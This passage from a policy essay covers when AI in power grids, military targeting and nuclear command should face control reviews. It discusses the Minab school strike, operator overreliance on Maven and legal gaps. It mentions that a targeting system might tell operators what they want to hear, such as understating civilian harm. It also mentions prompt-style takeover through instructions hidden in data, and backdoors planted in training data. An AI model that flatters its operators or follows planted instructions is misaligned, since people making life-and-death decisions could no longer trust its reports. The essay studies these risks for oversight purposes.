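The reserve of spare capacity matters most. Suppose the region needs 20,000 megawatts and its largest power station produces 1,000. If the AI is allowed to lower the reserve to save money, it might schedule only 20,400 megawatts. When the largest station fails, the region is 600 megawatts short and operators have to disconnect customers. If engineers instead fix the reserve at 1,000 megawatts, the same failure leaves just enough power, even though the model is no more capable.

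Stix and colleagues also want reviewers to trace how a failure could spread to other systems, and to repeat the review whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one. They estimate the cost of a fictional scenario in which AI systems that manage energy cause long blackouts. They assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months, which is 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is.

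### Four degrees of integration

"Using AI in the control room" can mean very different things. A useful way to separate them is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing:

| Degree | What the AI does | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Recommends a schedule, which the operator enters separately | Nothing changes |
| Confirmation | Prepares the schedule and waits for approval | Nothing changes |
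| Veto | Announces the schedule and sends it after a delay | The schedule takes effect |
| Direct control | Sends the schedule at once | The schedule takes effect |

The largest step is from requiring an operator to confirm an action to letting the AI system act unless the operator vetoes it, because the action then goes ahead if the operator is distracted or overloaded. A full control review should come before an operator gives an AI system that authority. Reviewers can see this change beforehand in the access settings, as they can with authority over objectives.

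Confirmation can be weaker than it looks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who receive an AI's recommendations may stop exercising judgement and simply approve them. Sometimes they don't have time to do otherwise. If a system makes 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift and each takes five minutes to check, one operator can check at most 96. The system in effect has direct control over the other 144. Confirmation, like the approval of a successor system, should therefore count only if staff have the time and information to refuse.

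AI systems that only give advice need a review in fewer cases, mainly when people have nothing else to rely on. The Ohio alarms did not even give advice, but the operators had come to depend on them. Whatever role an AI system has, operators should therefore also need a review before removing an independent safeguard, such as a separate alarm or a regular inspection, because the system seems to make it unnecessary.

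### The rules so far

Four sets of rules or guidance treat use in critical infrastructure roughly as a trigger for safety review: the EU's AI Act, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, was one of nine agencies from seven countries that wrote the *Principles*.

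| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The provider of the system | Risks, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security | Before sale or first use, from 2 December 2027 |
| US federal memorandum | The agency using the AI | Test results and a written impact assessment | Before use, with a deadline of April 2026 for existing uses |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | The infrastructure operator | Whether AI is needed, its effect on safety, and the fallback | Before live use, and continuously afterwards |
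| Montana | The infrastructure operator | Its own policy for managing risk | After deployment, with no deadline |

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers assess these systems themselves, without an outside body. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. A private company that installs a grid scheduler in November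 2027 could therefore run it for years without this assessment.

The category is also narrower than its name suggests. McCann FitzGerald reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a government has designated its operator as a "critical entity". The guidelines are not binding, but they show how officials read the law.

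The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page for companies, are hard to reconcile. A tool that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of coming outages isn't, because it is only one of several precautions and a false warning would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which were the problem in Ohio. The Commission also excludes a forecasting system from the high-risk category because its link to harm isn't direct, although it accepts that the system's errors "can affect grid stability".

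The grid scheduler might escape as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that brought the delay, states in its preamble that the provider's intended purpose determines whether a system has a safety function, and that systems meant only for automation or better performance have none. A company could sell the scheduler as a way to cut costs, even if it directly controlled every power station. Another law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, describes a second route in the Commission's guidance, under which a system counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. That route fits the scheduler much better, but the forecasting example suggests that officials may apply it narrowly.

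The American memorandum, M-25-21, classifies AI by how much an agency relies on it instead of by the seller's purpose. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and AI used for safety-critical functions of dams, power grids and similar infrastructure is presumed to qualify. Advice can therefore count if an agency mainly relies on it. Agencies must test such systems, have an independent reviewer within the agency check the impact assessment, and stop any use that doesn't comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The memorandum's definition is probably the best of the four, but it covers only the federal government's own uses. It would apply to a dam that a federal agency runs but not to a private power company.

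The most practical advice is voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners. They recommend that operators test AI on separate equipment first, limit AI's active control of machinery unless a person is involved, and decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Where possible, operators should send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, so staff need to practice the manual fallback.

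An earlier text of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* was much stronger than the final law. It required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan. Legislators removed the shutdown duty before the governor signed the bill in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The law now requires only a reasonable risk policy, written after deployment, and a plan made under federal rules satisfies that requirement. The removal of the shutdown duty is regrettable because it was close to the "stop" part of a control review.

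### Chatbots, maintenance tools and shared models

A general chatbot in a control room is usually harmless. Staff may use it to summarise a manual or draft a shift report, and reviewing every such use would be unnecessary. It becomes a safety risk when an operator asks it which valve to close during an emergency. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can invent plausible but false answers.

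Montana's definition of critical AI excludes tools that give information or recommendations in natural language if a use policy forbids unlawful content, so a chatbot that recommends valve settings could be exempt. In the EU, the chatbot's provider probably never intended it as a safety component, but a company that gives it that purpose can take on the provider's duties. A better rule would require a review when the operator directs staff in its procedures to rely on the chatbot for safety decisions, or when someone connects it to the controls. Managers would also have to watch for informal reliance, which procedures and access records won't show.

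Maintenance tools can put the power supply at risk, although they look safer because they only predict when equipment will need repair. CISA's guidance includes a fictional example of a tool that is meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. Missing a failing part would be worse, especially if the company achieved those savings by cancelling inspections. One missed fault could then disconnect a generator, overload the lines that bring in replacement power, and cause a wider blackout.

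The Commission does not count predictive maintenance as a safety function when other safeguards work independently, which is sensible at the time of installation. But according to McCann FitzGerald, it does count detecting faults that directly threaten the infrastructure. The same tool can therefore come to serve a safety function when a manager cancels the inspections that acted as an independent safeguard, even if the software stays the same. Operators who check the trigger only at installation would miss this change, so removing a safeguard should require its own review.

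Shared dependence is the most difficult of these cases because the risk can arise without any single operator doing anything risky. If ten power companies use forecasting tools that each fail on 1% of days, and the tools fail independently, the chance that at least five fail on the same day is about one in 40 million. If all ten use one model that fails everywhere at once, the chance is one in a hundred. Each company sees the same 1% failure rate in both cases. The risk in real systems would be somewhere between these two figures, since the companies use different data and settings.

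In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A faulty update to a popular AI model could cause similar disruption, and the fault might be harder to notice because the model would keep producing plausible answers.

None of the four sets of rules takes into account how many operators depend on the same model. Reed and colleagues point out that nobody in an AI supply chain sees the whole system, because developers don't know how customers will use a model and customers don't know all its weaknesses. A regulator could ask operators which models they use, and require a joint review once the companies relying on one model supply, say, a quarter of a region's electricity. The right share would depend on how much demand the region could meet if those companies all failed at once.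 The review could also require the provider to update the model for a few customers at a time.

### AI in the hands of attackers

A setting trigger applies to AI that an operator has chosen to install. It doesn't cover an attacker who uses AI to break into a power company, because the operator hasn't authorized the attacker's model, which may run on another continent. Capability tests, such as those behind OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, are a better way to find models that could help with such attacks. The operator's main protection is ordinary security.

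The two dangers combine when an attacker takes over the installed AI, for instance by hiding instructions in data it reads. A control review should test for such takeovers, because the attacker would gain whatever permissions the AI has. This is another reason to deny the grid scheduler access to switches it doesn't need.

### Objections and replies

A review at this point comes late. The developer finished the model long ago, someone may already have stolen it, and a water company can't retrain it, which is a good reason not to rely only on triggers based on deployment setting. But the developer couldn't have examined the connections earlier, because it didn't know where customers would install the model, and the water company can still refuse the system or restrict its permissions. The timing is indefensible only when the review follows deployment, as in Montana. Reed and colleagues argue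 that after-the-fact oversight works poorly for autonomous AI, and note that regulators of AI that controls physical processes, such as self-driving cars, tend to require testing and certification first.

The scope of "critical" is also unclear. Stix and colleagues note that European and American lists cover different sectors. Montana's list, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), includes electrical control centres and water treatment plants, but also prisons and cable television lines. It comes from a trespassing law, and a place worth guarding against trespassers isn't always one where an AI error would be dangerous. A fixed list does make it clear to companies whether they are covered. Legislators could keep the list and also ask whether a system's worst possible output, or its failure, would put people in danger before staff could take over. A prison would then need a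 review for software that controls the cell doors, but not for software that orders food.

Small operators have a fair complaint about cost. A town's water company may have three engineers and no one who understands machine learning. One reason the EU gave for its postponement was unexpectedly heavy compliance work, caused partly by late technical standards. The amendment also simplified paperwork for smaller firms. Exempting small operators altogether would be a mistake, because a small company may be a town's only source of water. The provider could test the product once for all its customers, leaving each operator to check its own connections, permissions and fallback. However, cheap approval for one popular product encourages more operators to buy it, which increases shared dependence.

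Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Suppose a maintenance tool would prevent two serious failures a year. Holding it back for a three-month review would then result in half an additional failure on average. If there is a 10% chance that the tool has a hidden flaw that would cause ten failures, a review that reliably finds the flaw prevents one failure on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 2%, the review prevents only 0.2 failures on average and does more harm than good. Stix and colleagues accept that limits on AI systems make them less useful, and they expect the pressure to loosen those limits to grow.

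The operator can avoid much of this loss by running the tool as an adviser during the review, while the old inspections continue, and comparing its predictions with what the inspectors find. The grid scheduler can produce a schedule every day for several months without sending it to any power station. Engineers then learn how it behaves in storms and heatwaves, and the company gets some of the benefit before deciding whether to let it act. This works less well for systems that are useful only because they act faster than people, such as automatic protection against a sudden power failure. For those, operators have to rely more on simulations and on limits that the AI can't change.

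## Military decision support

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions to commanders, who formally decide. As with an advisory grid scheduler, its recommendations in principle have no effect until a person acts on them. But a bad recommendation can get people killed, and the main civilian rules don't apply. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and the White House memorandum on federal AI exempts national security systems.

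### From sensor data to a ranked list

Militaries have used decision support software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early versions followed decision trees written by experts, while newer ones learn patterns from data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Georgetown University researchers, sorts the proposed uses into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness includes mapping enemy forces and noticing unusual ship movements. Planning includes choosing artillery targets and matching weapons to them. Predictions range from when a vehicle will need repair to whether a country will become unstable.

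*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how one system could do several of these jobs in a row. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already nearby. The new plan uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

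Some armed forces already use systems like this. Israel's Lavender gives people risk scores based on their phone records, social media connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, looks for buildings and other structures. Wood and colleagues note that most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel has compared the software to a glorified spreadsheet and says a person approves every strike.

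The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it lets staff plan strikes in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude supplied it with document summaries.

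### Why a person's approval may not be enough

The simplest problem is that a system can propose targets faster than an operator can check them. A faster system can also make more mistakes in total, even if it is more accurate. A slow process that picks 100 targets and gets 2% wrong makes two mistakes, while a fast one that picks 1,000 and gets 1% wrong makes ten.

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worse when a system merges many steps of analysis into one recommendation. Operators are also more likely to accept a recommendation that fits what they already believe. The system might learn to give the answers they prefer, such as low estimates of civilian harm when high ones would complicate the mission.

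Even an operator with plenty of time may not see enough information to disagree with the software. If the software reduces 5,000 possible sites to 50, the commander compares those 50 and may never learn what evidence was missing. An early error can also make later safeguards falsely reassuring. For example, if a database lists a school as a barracks, an estimate of civilian harm based on that record may leave out the children there.

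How often operators should disagree with a system depends on the task. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and concern recognising objects in images, so they don't measure how good Maven's recommendations are now. But they show why users need to know the conditions in which a system has passed tests.

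### Weapons reviews and the gap between them

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to conduct a legal review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

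The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 adds a separate review for autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version defines these as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a system before formal development and again before its use in the field.

A system that recommends targets can fall outside both reviews in four steps:

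1. The software doesn't physically injure anyone or damage anything. A US Air Force instruction, for example, has defined weapons as devices designed to do those things, so the software isn't a weapon under that definition.
2. The missile is a weapon, but it has already passed its legal review. Choosing its targets in a new way doesn't change the missile, so nobody has to review it again.
3. An operator selects the target, so the software and missile together are not an autonomous weapon.
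4. They might count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which may find and prioritise targets as long as an operator makes the selection. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision support systems. They blame the assumption that such systems preserve human judgement because they influence the use of force without carrying it out.

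Lawyers disagree mostly about the first two steps. On a narrow reading of Article 36, software that informs an attack is no more a weapon than a map or a radio, and the commander has a separate legal duty to verify each target. On a broader reading, "means or method of warfare" includes how a force finds and chooses targets. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, argued in 2020 that the duty to review can extend to decision support systems. The narrow reading is easier to apply, since almost everything an army owns informs its attacks in some way. But it works badly for software that proposes targets, because such software can weaken the commander's verification.

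Even on the broad reading, Article 36 would provide only part of a control review, because it concerns whether using a system would be lawful. Reviewers could find that a system has lawful uses without establishing whether its operators understand its recommendations, can correct its data, or could keep working if they had to switch it off.

### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. These figures don't show that Maven chose all the targets or was allowed to attack without approval.

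One of the sites hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings, and the school also had its own website. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

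In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said the compound was probably on a target list the military had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike. The reviewers would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images only if something looked wrong. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

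Another explanation appeared in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The military's software for developing targets had displayed such warnings.

Bloomberg reported in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, that AI was among the causes. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. The pace of the attack also left less time for further checks. The military had cut the teams that work on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people.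 The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies.

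These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the outdated record and failed to correct it, and Maven may have worked as its makers intended and still passed the error on. The ignored alerts are harder to reconcile with users' expectation that Maven would warn them. The two accounts could involve different programs or staff, and only the military's own records are likely to settle the question.

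Those records remain secret. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By September the full report had been nearly complete for months, according to Bloomberg's sources, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. A published United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not publicly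 accepted responsibility.

If Bloomberg's account is right, a control review before the war could have exposed the misunderstanding about Maven with little effort. Reviewers could have added fifty records they knew were outdated, run an exercise at wartime speed, and counted how many of those records reached the final list. That would have tested the staff and the software together, which matters because each can look adequate when tested alone.

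The reports about ignored alerts also suggest that a warning is not enough if busy staff can dismiss it without a review. An effective trigger would keep a target off the list until a named person had checked it again.

### Three proposals and the triggers they imply

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations to the Pentagon:

- **Accountability.** Update Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support. A named person would answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. The systems would also keep readable records of their reasoning and undergo legal review as a "means or method of warfare".
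- **Research and testing.** Pay for more tests, including simulations under time pressure, and for defences against tampering. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data, or hide behaviour in it that appears only under certain conditions.
- **Purchasing standards.** Buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow their operators' intent.
- **Training.** Teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail.

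The accountability and purchasing recommendations imply that a review is due before a military buys or starts using an AI system to generate targets or recommend lethal force. This is the clearest trigger, and contracts and budgets make it fairly easy to check. The rule that operators must review every target is harder to put into practice, because operators working at high speed could end up giving the hurried approval the rule is meant to prevent. The rule needs a minimum staffing level or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

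Probasco and colleagues offer commanders a framework for deciding whether to use a system, based on whether its scope is well defined, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well the operator and the machine work together. A model that finds flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany, for example, because the landscape looks different. They are particularly wary of language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to drones, since operators will probably use such a tool for untested tasks. They also want extra scrutiny of predictions about human behaviour, because an enemy's next move is uncertain in a similar way to a coin toss. More data can improve an estimate of how often the coin lands heads, but won't reveal the next toss.

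This framework suggests reviewing a system again after its original approval when a military uses it for a new task or in a new region, when its data pass a fixed age, or when fewer people check its output than in the tests. Minab might have met the conditions on data and staffing. Someone would have to set the limits beforehand, because a commander in a hurry could otherwise decide that a change is minor.

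Replacing the underlying model should count as such a change too. In October, Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Even if the change went smoothly, a new model can make different mistakes, which staff who have learned to catch the old model's mistakes may miss.

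Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, argued in 2025 that military AI should meet the established standards for safety-critical systems, which long predate today's AI, rather than the looser risk thresholds that AI companies have developed for themselves. In safety-critical engineering, the worse the possible harm, the lower the acceptable chance of failure and the stronger the evidence a developer must provide. The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, includes a category for software that only supplies safety-related information to an operator, so software isn't exempt merely because it only gives advice.

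A military decision support system is due for review whenever a wrong output could contribute to deaths, even if a person makes the final decision. This threshold avoids the argument about what counts as a weapon, but evidence that the system is reliable could be very hard to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble wartime use, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

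| Proposal | What would start a review | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Plans to buy or use AI for generating targets or recommending lethal force | May miss general tools that staff use informally |
| Probasco and colleagues | Use outside the tested tasks, regions, data or staffing | Someone has to notice and report the change |
| AI Now | Any output that could contribute to deaths | Covers a great many systems and needs extensive testing |

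The trigger on buying or using targeting systems is probably the best starting point, because a military can apply it without measuring anything. It should be combined with the trigger on later changes, since a system can pass its review and then become dangerous when the staff who work with it leave. The severity standard is more useful for deciding how thorough the review should be.

### Secrecy, delay and the breadth of "AI"

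Outsiders can't review a system if they don't know what it does, and militaries have good reasons to hide how they find targets. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a trigger has been met. Reviewers who have security clearance and work outside the command using the system could solve part of this problem. They could give their full findings to a legislative committee and publish only the date of the review, its general conclusion and whether the military had accepted it. But the Minab strike is a discouraging precedent, because even members of Congress had to demand findings about it afterward.

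The objection about delay is stronger when time is short. If an enemy launcher will move in ten minutes, a slow check may let it fire. But a review of the system itself can take place before a war and needn't delay any strike. At Minab, the target was a building the military had listed for years, so there had been plenty of time to check it. Directive 3000.09 allows a senior official to waive the autonomous weapons review in cases of urgent military need. A similar waiver for decision support would be reasonable if it expired after a short period, so that it didn't become permanent during a long war.

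Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. Checking results after each strike wouldn't delay the strike and would help reviewers find repeated errors. It can't replace the earlier review, because it doesn't help the people harmed by the first error.

Wood and colleagues object to treating "AI" as one category. The American military uses AI to search its own regulations, which one official estimates are over 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. Armed forces also use AI, or are developing it, to predict repairs, refuel aircraft in flight and nominate people to kill. The risks differ so much that Wood and colleagues want regulators to name the particular type of system and its purpose instead of discussing "AI". They are right that a trigger for "military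 AI" would produce a huge number of false alarms. A trigger for AI that generates targets already follows most of their advice.

A trigger that only names types of system isn't enough, because staff can put a harmless system to a dangerous use. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. A list of targeting systems would probably not have included that chatbot. Wood and colleagues themselves note that software for processing intelligence can make exactly the same errors as software that nominates targets. The trigger therefore has to cover any AI output that a military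 uses as a main basis for a decision to use force.

### Nuclear command

US nuclear weapons policy focuses on keeping people in charge of the decision to launch. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should keep control over that decision, though their statement was not a binding treaty.

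This leaves a gap similar to the one in Directive 3000.09, because a president could personally order a launch on the basis of a false warning from an AI system. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those critical to executing it. But a person in the loop may have only minutes to judge a warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

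AI could make such doubt harder by combining several sources into one confident assessment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a strong bias towards escalation under time pressure. A trigger for nuclear command should therefore apply before a military uses AI for early warning, attack assessment or advice on how to respond, even if the system isn't connected to the weapons. The review should check that officers can still see the original sensor readings and that at least one source of warning doesn't depend on the same model.

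## Combining triggers in one rule

Most existing AI rules combine several conditions. A rule can require a review when any one condition holds, when all of them hold, or when an official weighs them together and decides that they justify one.

### What combining does to errors

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator monitors 100 systems, 5 of which are dangerous. A compute trigger fires on 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the harmless ones. A permission trigger, based on what a system may do without approval, fires on 60% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones.

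Assume also that the triggers err independently, so a system that one trigger gets wrong is no more likely than others to fool the other. A rule that needs either trigger then misses a dangerous system only when both triggers miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time. A rule that needs both raises a false alarm only when both fire on the same harmless system, or 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. The average results are:

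| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute trigger alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| Permission trigger alone | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Either | 4.6 | 0.4 | 26.6 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

A rule that requires both triggers produces hardly any false alarms but misses more than half of the dangerous systems. A rule that requires only one of them misses very few, but about 27 of its 31 reviews find nothing, which is tolerable only if the reviews are light.

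A regulator can also use the two rules for different levels of review. In this example, a system that sets off exactly one trigger has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, while one that sets off both has a 56% chance. One trigger could therefore lead to a short examination and two to a full control review.

The simplest way to weigh conditions together is to count them. Suppose the regulator adds a setting trigger that is as accurate as the permission trigger and also errs independently. The regulator then reviews any system that sets off at least two of the three triggers. This rule catches 3.7 dangerous systems on average, with 4.4 false alarms. It finds almost as many dangerous systems as the compute trigger alone, with less than a quarter of the false alarms.

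These gains shrink or disappear if the triggers miss the same dangerous systems. For example, a trigger based on the cost of training could replace the permission trigger, with the same rates of 60% and 10%. Cost depends mostly on compute, so both triggers would probably miss a small model distilled from a large one. In the extreme case, the cost trigger fires only on systems that the compute trigger also flags, and combining the two provides no more information than using one alone. "Either" then catches 4 dangerous systems with 19 false alarms, the same as the compute trigger, and "both" catches 3 with 9.5 false alarms, the same as the cost trigger.

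SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that required both 10^26 operations and a $100 million training cost, had this weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added the cost test because cheaper computing would otherwise bring ordinary models under the bill. The test would have helped with that, since $100 million buys twice as many operations when the price halves, but it would not have helped catch dangerous models that needed little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

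### The EU's list of criteria

The EU's AI Act puts a weighted rule inside an "either" rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can qualify as having systemic risk either through the 10^25 FLOP presumption or through a decision by the Commission. For that decision the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Council of the EU published with the rest of the law:

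- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

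The annex gives no weights or pass mark. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, calls for an "overall assessment". Officials can therefore designate an unusually capable model that used little compute, which a fixed formula might miss, but a developer below 10^25 FLOP can't work out beforehand whether its model will qualify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, a developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and needs new reasons.

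The first three criteria on the list mostly measure the same thing, because training compute depends on the number of parameters and training tokens. A distilled model could score low on all three, and officials who counted this as three separate signs of safety would be making the mistake in the cost example. User numbers are a different kind of evidence, but they don't exist until the model is available. Benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools probably add the most to a compute threshold, and officials can examine all of them before release.

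### Pairing compute with money

California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Revenue mainly shows that a company can afford to comply. Unlike the permission trigger in the invented example, it isn't evidence of danger, so adding it exempts dangerous and harmless systems alike from the heavier duties. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the largest model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. The legislature partly recognised this problem in its findings, accepting, according to AGORA's copy of the law, that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

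Spending is a better measure, because a company has to spend money to train a very large model but doesn't have to earn any. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Switching to California's revenue test made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it also exempted rich laboratories without a product from New York's heavier duties, as California's law already did. A spending test may return in California. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would pair a threshold of $1 billion in research spending with a compute threshold.

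### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company itself the main trigger. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They also mention variants triggered by either of two kinds of spending, or by high spending combined with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP.

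Their best argument is that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method that makes models far more capable. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold, or combine a capable agent that has little knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has a lot. A rule about the company would cover all of these cases, which a rule about individual models could miss.

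A company-level threshold also avoids some questions of definition. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because of its origin, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. Under their proposal, the developer is covered either way. It also doesn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a "new" one, because it can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

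They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank partly because its products can suddenly become risky if its procedures fail. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. The bank comparison fits fairly well for a company that constantly updates its models and uses them to build others. It is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls it.

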